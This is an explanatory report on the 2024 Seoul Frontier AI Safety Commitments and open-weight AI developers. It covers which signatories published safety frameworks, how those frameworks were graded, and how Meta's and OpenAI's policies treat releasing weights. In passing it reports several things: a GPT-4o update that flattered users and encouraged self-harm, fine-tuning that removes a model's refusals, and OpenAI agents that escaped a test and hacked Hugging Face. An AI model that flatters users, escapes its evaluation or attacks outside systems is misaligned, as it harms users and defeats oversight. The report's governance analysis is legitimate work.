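# Open-weight developers and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

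## What did the companies promise in Seoul, and does the promise cover releasing weights?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it measures severe risks from its most capable models and what it does when those risks grow too large. Each also promised to hold back any model whose risks it could not reduce enough. Four more companies signed later. Some of the twenty signatories keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them. Others, such as Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, have let anyone download at least some of theirs. All twenty signed the same text, which hardly addresses giving models away, so it takes some reading to tell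 whether it requires anything of companies that do.

### What releasing weights means

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model uses them to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey that grew out of an earlier summit, sorts the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, customers can use it through a chatbot or send it requests from their own programs through an API (application programming interface). Some may also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. At all these levels, the developer keeps the weights private. At the fifth level, the developer posts them for download, which makes the model open-weight. Most open-weight models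 are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers hold back the training code and data.

A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, close accounts, and quickly change or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to someone who has downloaded the weights. Filters are separate programs that the user can leave out. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can do it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious.

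The same paper uses two OpenAI models to illustrate why release is final. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published that model's weights in August, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which deters casual misusers but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.

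The benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings without permission, as several did with R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A hospital or ministry can run a model without sending its data to a third party, and people who could never pay for training can adapt one to a minority language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that these gains may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

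### From Bletchley to Seoul

Before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Six did, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government also issued a guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which opens with a method called "responsible capability scaling". Under this method, a developer decides in advance how much risk is too much, attaches safeguards to each level of risk, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a level before the safeguards for it are ready. The core of the Seoul commitments follows this method closely.

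Participants at Bletchley also discussed open release, in a session chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They credited open models with transparency and research value, but noted that a dangerous one is "impossible to withdraw" after release. In another session, led by Britain's technology secretary Michelle Donelan, participants concluded that company policies were a baseline and did not replace government regulation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes both points.

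The pledge came six months later, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted together. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies that signed. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. They agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On 7 February, British officials added more companies to the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the total as twenty,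 with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI among the newcomers.

### The eight commitments

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show that they have done so by publishing a framework on severe risks. They may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. They also affirm a list of current good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) and helping users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound.

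Eight numbered commitments follow, under three headings that the drafters call outcomes. Five belong to the first outcome, the effective management of risk:

- I. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment, and consider how well the safeguards hold up against foreseeable use and misuse.
- II. Set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, and keep checking how close a model is to them.
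- III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
- IV. Lay down what happens when a model reaches a threshold, up to and including not building or deploying it.
- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all of the above.

The second outcome, accountability, has one:

- VI. Adhere to I–V, and assign people and money inside the company to see to it.

The third, transparency, has two:

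- VII. Publish how all this is going, except where publication would raise risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Governments may still receive the details.
- VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Commitment IV is the commitment that might require a company to give up a model. Suppose a company sets its threshold at serious help to someone attacking a power grid. It tests a new model, finds that the model gives such help, adds safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it tries further safeguards, and if none are enough, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

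The company makes the judgement at every step. It sets the threshold, with input from trusted outsiders and from its home government "as appropriate", and it may proceed if it judges the remaining risk low enough. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), described the thresholds as risks that each company would itself deem intolerable. However, a company has to explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached the thresholds.

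### Where weights come into the text

The commitments mention model weights twice, both times in connection with security. In the list of good practices, the companies promise to "protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" against hackers and disloyal staff. Commitment III gives security controls for "unreleased model weights" as an example of a safeguard. No sentence covers publishing weights. The drafters evidently knew that some signatories would release their weights, since the word "unreleased" would otherwise be unnecessary. Under this wording, the duty to protect weights ends when they are released.

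Commitment IV covers deployment, which most naturally includes posting a model for anyone to run, although the signatories did not define "deploy". The best evidence of how the British hosts understood the word is their guide from seven months earlier, which lists "Irreversible deployment, for example, open-sourcing of models" among the stages of deployment. It advises deploying in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Donelan used similar language when the Seoul summit closed, saying in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the agreements for companies were about "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

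If that is right, the same words set a harder test for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. Under commitment I, a safeguard counts only as far as it works against foreseeable misuse, and one of the most foreseeable misuses is someone stripping the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A filter that brings a hosted model under the threshold does almost nothing once the weights are public. If a company discovers after launch that its hosted model has crossed a threshold, it can take the model down, but an open-weight developer can no longer meaningfully comply at that point, so its compliance depends entirely on the tests before release.

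The alternative reading is that the signatories left open release to each company's discretion, and there is decent evidence for this too. Soon after Bletchley, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged governments in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* to prohibit the open-sourcing of any model trained with 10^25 or more floating-point operations, the basic calculations developers use to measure the scale of a training run. The companies' pledge contains no similar rule, though the proposal was meant for states, so this is fairly weak evidence about what the companies intended. Two signatories also used the launch announcement to praise open models, which suggests they did not think they had just accepted a restriction on releasing them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, pointed to the company's newly released Llama 3 and called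 wide access to the technology essential. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, described her organisation as "committed to open source its large language models".

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so a company breaks the pledge if it publishes the weights of a model it has judged to be over its own threshold. But each company sets that threshold, and can set it so high or define it so loosely that no release would cross it. Clegg could sincerely support both the pledge and open release if he expected Meta's models to stay under Meta's threshold. How much the pledge restricts open weights therefore depends mostly on what each company wrote in its framework.

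### A developer six months behind

The commitments may not cover an open-weight developer's models at all. They apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On the natural reading, this threshold rises whenever a leading developer releases a better model, so models just behind the new one drop out of the definition without becoming less capable.

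The best open-weight models are typically only slightly behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. Semafor reported in August 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

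Imagine that a hypothetical signatory is six months behind a rival. In September, the rival launches the most capable model in the world. The model can find and exploit software flaws well enough to cross the rival's threshold, so the rival offers it only through an API, with filters and identity checks that bring the risk back down. The following March, the signatory finishes a model that is equally good at hacking, but by then the rival has released a better one. Taken literally, the definition excludes the signatory's model because it does not match the most advanced models of March. The signatory can therefore argue that it owes no risk assessment under commitment I and no restraint under commitment IV, and it posts the weights. The pledge thus covers this level of hacking skill when the rival offers it with safeguards, but no longer covers it when anyone can download it without them.

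The company might add that its release changes little, because a model with the same ability has been on sale since September. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other models and tools. The argument is weaker here than it looks, because the March model in effect lacks the safeguards that came with the September model.

The loophole's weakest point may be that the definition has no rule for comparing models. A model that trails the leaders on average can still match them at hacking, the skill that matters in this example. The text also leaves unclear whether the benchmark moves as models improve. The British guide of 2023 contains nearly the same definition, but with "today's most advanced models" where the Seoul text has "the most advanced models". If the benchmark is the best models of May 2024, when the companies signed, it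 is fixed and the March model easily meets it. But a fixed benchmark would soon cover a great many ordinary models, which is unlikely to have been the aim. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants legal definitions of frontier models to evolve with the technology for this reason, so that heavy duties fall on few developers. It also warns that too narrow a definition would miss risky systems.

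The company signed the commitments, and their opening paragraph includes the undertaking to publish a framework. According to the launch announcement, each of the sixteen signatories would publish one, with no exception for those a few months behind the leaders. A signatory that has fallen behind can argue that a particular model is exempt. Its case for having no framework at all is much weaker, although it could still argue that a framework for frontier models would not apply to anything until it builds a frontier model.

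### What the pledge lacks

The commitments are explicitly voluntary and have no legal force. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international safety reports, welcomed them at the launch but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The British government agreed for a time. In January 2025 a minister told Parliament that it intended to put binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, building on the Seoul and Bletchley pledges (UK Parliament, 2025). In May 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins was still asking where the AI bill was. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied by talking about economic growth and did not mention a bill (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). That September, after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, the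 chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan asking whether voluntary commitments remain sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The signatories also did not appoint an inspector. A company that lets no outsider check its adherence can satisfy commitment VIII by saying so. In July 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour the pledge. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," and added that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark was also asked that day whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Her answer repeats the expectation but does not say whether Google had complied (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). In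 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the promises in the published frameworks too vague to determine whether companies had kept them.

The text sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, and companies already had a mixed record of keeping similar promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from the month before that three of four developers had yet to let the British institute test their models before release, as they had agreed to do at Bletchley. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. The Seoul text mentions weights only in connection with securing them.

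The pledge has no entry condition either. Some treaties take effect only after enough countries have joined, but each Seoul signatory took on its promises at once, regardless of who else signed. The text does not release a company from commitment IV if a developer outside the pledge has published something just as dangerous, nor does it put such a developer at any disadvantage.

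## Which signatories release model weights, and which of them published a safety framework?

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. They include four of the ten companies that mainly released their model weights and eight of the ten that mainly kept theirs closed. This gap depends heavily on the classification of Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and 01.AI, which are hard to place in either group.

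### Who gives models away

Fifteen of the signatories have released the weights of at least one general-purpose language model since the start of 2024, so signatories now differ more in whether they release their best models than in whether they release any. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI keep their best models closed and release smaller ones. Google, for example, sells access to Gemini and releases the weights of Gemma. Naver has done the same since 2025. xAI has released older versions of Grok after newer ones replaced them. Meta, Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute were releasing the weights of their best models when they signed in May 2024.

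The table lists the ten companies with mainly open models first. MLex (2025) reported that the four late signatories (NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined on 7 February 2025, so their entries describe what they offered then. The fourth column names one model per company and, where the weights are public, the month the weights were released. Nobody can take back published weights, so a model from 2025 is still available in late 2026, but an old date may mean that the company has since changed its release practices.

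| Signatory | Main models when it signed | Open weights when it signed | Open weights in late 2026 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Open | Command R+ | Command A Reasoning (August 2025) | Yes |
| G42 | Open | Jais | K2 Think (September 2025) | Yes |
| IBM | Open | Granite | Granite 4.0 (October 2025) | Narrower document only |
| Meta | Open | Llama 3 | Llama 4 (April 2025), but the newer Muse Spark is closed | Yes, revised April 2026 |
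| MiniMax | Open | MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax-M2.5 (February 2026) | No, as of early 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Open, except the strongest | Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | No, as of June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Open | Nemotron-4 340B | Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Open | Falcon 2 | Falcon-H1 (May 2025) | No, as of early 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Open, except the strongest | ChatGLM3-6B | GLM-5 (February 2026) | No, as of June 2026 |
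| 01.AI | Open, except the strongest | Yi-1.5 | Yi-1.5 (May 2024) | No, as of early 2026 |
| Amazon | Closed | None | None (Nova 2 is closed) | Yes |
| Anthropic | Closed | None | None (Claude Opus 5.5 is closed) | Yes, revised 2026 |
| Google | Closed | Gemma, a smaller model | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Yes, revised April 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Closed | None | None (Inflection 3.0 is closed) | No, as of early 2026 |
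| Magic | Closed | None | None (LTM-2-mini is closed) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Closed | Phi-3, a smaller model | Phi-4 (January 2025) | Yes |
| Naver | Closed | None | HyperCLOVA X SEED (April 2025), a smaller model | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | None since GPT-2 in 2019 | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Yes, revised April 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Closed | None | None (Gauss 2 is closed) | Narrower document only |
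| xAI | Closed | Grok-1, an older model | Grok 2.5 (August 2025), an older model | Yes, revised August 2025 |

Mistral, Zhipu and 01.AI are hard to classify because each released some models and kept others closed. In May 2024, Mistral offered Mixtral 8x22B for download but sold its stronger Mistral Large only as a service, and Zhipu had released the small ChatGLM3-6B but not GLM-4. 01.AI had made its reputation with the downloadable Yi models, but by the time it signed, its best model, Yi-Lightning, was closed. All three are in the open group here because they were mostly known for downloadable models. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP report published by eNCA, still describes Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) as makers of open models.

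This report counts Cohere as an open-weight developer, though a stricter definition might exclude it because its licence allows free use of its downloadable models only for non-commercial purposes. That restriction matters to businesses, but it does little to reduce the risks that the Seoul commitments address, because someone who wants to misuse a model is unlikely to be put off by the licence.

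Several companies have changed their release practices since they signed. OpenAI and Naver went from releasing the weights of none of their current language models to releasing some. Mistral now releases the weights of its strongest model. It announced Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 as its largest and most capable model, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 29 October. Meta moved in the opposite direction by withholding the weights of Muse Spark.

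### Twelve frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of the published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still counted twelve when METR updated it in December. The companies took nearly all their steps to meet this part of the pledge by the deadline or within weeks of it.

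METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had agreed to publish a framework but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on phones and other devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts both as failures, so it finds eight signatories in breach rather than six.

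The later evidence shows little change. Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, name the same six companies in a version of their paper revised in or after February 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and confirms that Mistral and Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no published framework. For 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, the evidence stops in early 2026, so a framework published since then would raise the total.

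Of the twelve companies METR counts as having published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so the commitments can have prompted at most nine. Fewer than twelve may have done what they promised, because METR includes documents that lack parts of what the Seoul text asks for. METR finds that nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs new safeguards), nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain both. Cohere's and NVIDIA's contain neither, although NVIDIA's does have conditions for halting development.

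That evidence alone is not enough to call those two documents breaches. The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, or the setting in which people use the model, and NVIDIA's framework ties its risk categories partly to intended use. But a company that never describes when it would hold back a model has not clearly met commitment IV, the promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay over the threshold.

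### Do open-weight developers deliver less?

By the table's classification, four of the ten companies with mainly open models published a safety framework: Cohere, G42, Meta and NVIDIA. Eight of the other ten did, all except Inflection AI and Samsung.

The result depends heavily on which companies count as open, but only slightly on what counts as a framework. Each row of the next table changes one decision to show its effect.

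| How the companies are counted | Open group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Main models open at signing, METR's twelve frameworks | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Same groups, accepting IBM's and Samsung's narrower documents | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Same groups, accepting only frameworks with both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
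| Strongest model open at signing, METR's twelve frameworks | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Any general-purpose weights released since 2024, METR's twelve frameworks | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The gap is 40 percentage points in each of the first three rows, whether the standard is lax or strict. In the fourth row, Mistral, Zhipu and 01.AI move to the closed group because each kept its best model closed when it signed. None of the three has published a framework, so moving them is enough to nearly eliminate the gap. There is no gap in the last row, which counts every company that releases the weights of any language model.

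The first row is still defensible. Mistral and Zhipu were already releasing the weights of capable models in 2024, and both have since released much stronger ones, so a classification that treats them as closed companies overlooks this. But the result depends on a judgement about three of the twenty companies.

Even if the first row is the right one, the small number of signatories limits what the comparison can show. If the twelve frameworks were distributed among the signatories at random, a gap of at least 40 points in either direction would appear about 17% of the time. If Mistral and Zhipu both published frameworks, the open group's rate would rise from 40% to 60%.

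Home country predicts whether a signatory published a framework better than openness does. Nine of the eleven American companies published one, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The two effects are hard to separate because seven of those nine non-American companies had mainly open models. Among the American companies, two of the three open ones and seven of the eight closed ones published a framework. Among the others, two of the seven open ones and one of the two closed ones did. Open companies published less often in both groups, but the gap was about 21 percentage points in each, compared with 40 overall, and the groups are so small that one more framework could reverse the order.

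The three companies that had frameworks before the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all in the closed group, which also raises that group's publication rate. Of the other seven closed companies, five (71%) published a framework. Releasing weights may have made companies somewhat less likely to publish one, but these figures can't establish that.

### What the graders found

Publishing a document is a low bar, and three organisations have tried to grade what the companies produced. The first was the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, whose Seoul Commitment Tracker covered the sixteen original signatories and used 10 February 2025 as the deadline. It checked each company against every component of the pledge, judging the written policies and, where there was evidence, how they were carried out. On 19 February, the Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had failed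 to fulfil every component, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

Six original signatories had no framework or only a narrower document, so the six F grades probably went to them. The ten companies that fell short included Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, which had published nothing. METR lists Meta as having delivered and the Midas Project lists it as having fallen short, because METR's index records whether a company has published a framework, while the Midas Project's tracker graded how fully each company had met the pledge. The tracker's grades are one organisation's opinion, given nine days after the deadline, and several companies have revised their frameworks since.

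Stelling and colleagues went into far more detail, scoring the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets in exemplary fashion. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

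All the scores are low. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The four companies with mainly open models got 24% (G42), 21% (Meta), 16% (NVIDIA) and 8% (Cohere), the lowest score of all. They average 17%, against 20% for the eight closed companies. The medians are nearly the same, at 18.5% for the open companies and 18% for the closed ones, so the open companies that published a framework did about as well as the typical closed company. The closed group's average is higher because of Anthropic and OpenAI.

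G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Without G42, the open companies' average falls to 15%. Meta's score slightly exceeds Google DeepMind's 20%, largely because Meta describes concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes firmer promises about monitoring models after release. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, which covers such scenarios, the highest of any company. However, the researchers scored only what the documents promise. A company could score well while setting thresholds too high for any model to reach, or while ignoring its own framework.

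Of the three gradings, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most recent and the only one to give separate marks to signatories without a framework after the first months. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, five with closed flagship models and four known for open ones.

For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Zhipu a D- and Mistral an F.

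Zhipu got a D- for its safety framework and Mistral got an F, although neither had published the framework it promised in the Seoul pledge. Where a company had published nothing, the institute gave the panel the general commitments the company had signed, for reference. These were the Seoul text itself for Mistral and, for Zhipu, a set of Chinese industry commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The institute acknowledges that Zhipu's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation and not the company's own leadership on safety. DeepSeek, which signed the same Chinese commitments but not the Seoul pledge, got an F. The difference between Zhipu's and Mistral's grades is therefore little evidence of who kept the Seoul pledge.

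The index also records how far each signatory has put its framework into practice. Meta, which has released many model weights, is listed as "substantially implemented", as is Anthropic, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still in progress. The institute relies on public documents and companies' survey answers, and it cannot verify the companies' claims.

### Why eight companies have no full framework

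The companies have said little about their reasons, so any explanation has to be inferred from their circumstances. The most charitable explanation is a shortage of staff. Writing a framework takes people who understand both the models and the risks, and carrying it out takes more people to test each model for dangerous abilities. A large company can spare a team for this more easily than a small one.

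This explanation doesn't fit well with which companies published. Magic, a coding start-up with a few dozen employees, has a framework, while IBM and Samsung, which are much larger, have only narrower documents. Companies also don't have to start from nothing, because METR offers example drafts, including one for developers that are not yet at the frontier. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 advanced NVIDIA chips in its own data centres, so it could surely afford to write a framework. The cost of testing is a better excuse than the cost of writing, but a company could have published a framework and said openly how little testing it could do.

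A change of business explains two cases better. Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and the remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses. 01.AI largely stopped training very large models around the start of 2025 and began building products on other companies' models. Neither had much use for a plan about dangerous frontier models after that, which may explain why they wrote no framework. But both companies signed after these changes, Inflection two months later and 01.AI about a month later, so it is unclear why they promised one.

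The Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung could argue that they do not build frontier models. The Institute's largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), compared with a trillion for Mistral Large 4. Samsung's document seems to follow the same reasoning, as it describes the risks of the models the company makes, which are small enough to run on a device. The Seoul text defines frontier AI so loosely that this is a reasonable argument about individual models. It is a less convincing reason to publish nothing, because Naver, Cohere and G42 were not at the frontier either and all three published a framework.

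It has become hard for Mistral to argue that its models are too weak to need a plan for severe risks, at least in cybersecurity. The company says Large 4 ranks among the top five models in the world on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an independent test of how well models find and fix security flaws. Zhipu's recent models make the same argument difficult for Zhipu.

Mistral may disagree with the premise behind safety frameworks. When AFP asked about its last place in the index, the company replied that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate over AI safety a cover for rivals' negligence and said Mistral would not slow down. The Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk. If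 they think the dangers are exaggerated, they may see little reason to promise to prepare for them. But Mistral did make that promise, and the Seoul text gave it plenty of room to write a framework on its own terms.

Zhipu's leadership, by contrast, does not seem dismissive. The company answered the institute's survey, which Mistral did not, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only head of the nine graded companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. However, Zhipu appears to leave the matter to the Chinese authorities, an approach the institute's reviewers criticised as "complete passivity". Chinese rules may well be stricter than a voluntary pledge in some respects, but a foreign reader cannot learn from them when Zhipu itself would withhold a model.

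Nobody was responsible for inspecting any of these companies' frameworks, and a company that published nothing faced little consequence beyond a poor grade from a nonprofit. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when the pledge was new, welcomed it but complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them. The lack of inspection helps explain why the count stayed at twelve after March 2025. Once the deadline had passed without consequences, a late company had no particular reason to publish at any particular time, or at all. It cannot explain why Cohere published a framework and Mistral did not, since neither faced an inspector.

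California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires those that sign to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. All five already had one, so the laws had so far improved existing frameworks more visibly than they had led other companies to publish their first.

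Mistral has signed the European code, so it may have written a framework and given it to the AI Office without publishing it. That would still not fulfill the Seoul pledge, because the companies promised a document the public could read.

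## What do the published frameworks say about releasing weights?

Meta and OpenAI currently have similar published rules for what they do before releasing a model's weights. Each company fine-tunes the model, trying to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, and compares the result with its thresholds. They differ more on how much a rival's behaviour can affect their decisions. Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a dangerous model could qualify for release because someone else had already released a similar one. Meta dropped most of this reasoning in April 2026. OpenAI's framework still lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

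### Which safeguards survive release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes three ways to stop a malicious user of a dangerous model. The model can refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it into answering. Human and automated monitors can spot the user and step in before the harm grows. The company can also restrict the model to people it trusts. Publishing the weights removes the monitors and access limits, leaving only the refusals.

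In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe giving gpt-oss-120b further training before its release that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it cannot stop attackers from doing the same after release.

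Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, people testing a hosted model's safeguards assume that an attacker can only send the model requests. If the weights are open, they must also consider an attacker who can retrain the model.

The earlier text was vaguer. Meta (2025) gave four examples of safeguards: fine-tuning, filtering out misuse, blocking users by country or sanctions list, and releasing a model in stages. Filtering and blocking need a service that Meta controls. Fine-tuning is reversible, and a staged release gives outsiders time to prepare but still ends with the weights public. Meta listed better monitoring of open models after release as a topic for future research. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2025 text, calls these safeguards unpromising. Its author thought Meta was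 mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less to uncover. This safeguard remains in place after the weights are released. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology tests. Such light filtering apparently makes little difference, although more thorough filtering might do better.

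### Meta's test in 2025

In its 2025 framework, Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent, three involving cyberattacks and fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, or ways someone might use a model to cause it. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help, for far less than the black-market price. Meta then worked out which abilities a model would need for each scenario, such as solving hacking challenges at a professional level, and tested for those.

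The results put a model at one of three levels:

- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant help towards any scenario. Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta does not release it, and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and no safeguard can fix this in the planned form of release. Meta stops development.

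At the critical level, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and repeat the assessment, and the model could then move down to the high level. If it found none, development would stay paused until adequate safeguards existed.

Meta considers a model critical only if it "uniquely" enables the scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose that Meta finishes a model that can carry out the corporate break-in unaided, and that no safeguard would hold once the weights were public. The model is critical if no other available model can do this. But if a rival had posted the weights of an equally capable model a month earlier, Meta's model would not be critical, even with the same abilities, because a criminal would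 not need it.

The high level would still rule out release, but its definition excludes models that enable a scenario, so a model that enables one without being unique fits neither high nor critical. The definition of moderate may then apply, because it depends on whether the model gives significant help, and Meta measured help against what people already had. Its glossary describes studies that compare a group using the new model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If the control group can download the rival's model, Meta's model adds little.

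The rival's release could even put the break-in outside the scope of Meta's framework. The framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could yet bring about with existing tools and resources. If the rival's model counts as an existing tool, the break-in is no longer net new, and a literal reading would have allowed Meta to publish. Meta could still have decided to be cautious, since its senior staff made the final judgement and the text sets no numerical limits.

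The 2025 text does not say whether a rival's model counts as available if the rival offers it only as a hosted service that denies access to criminals.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

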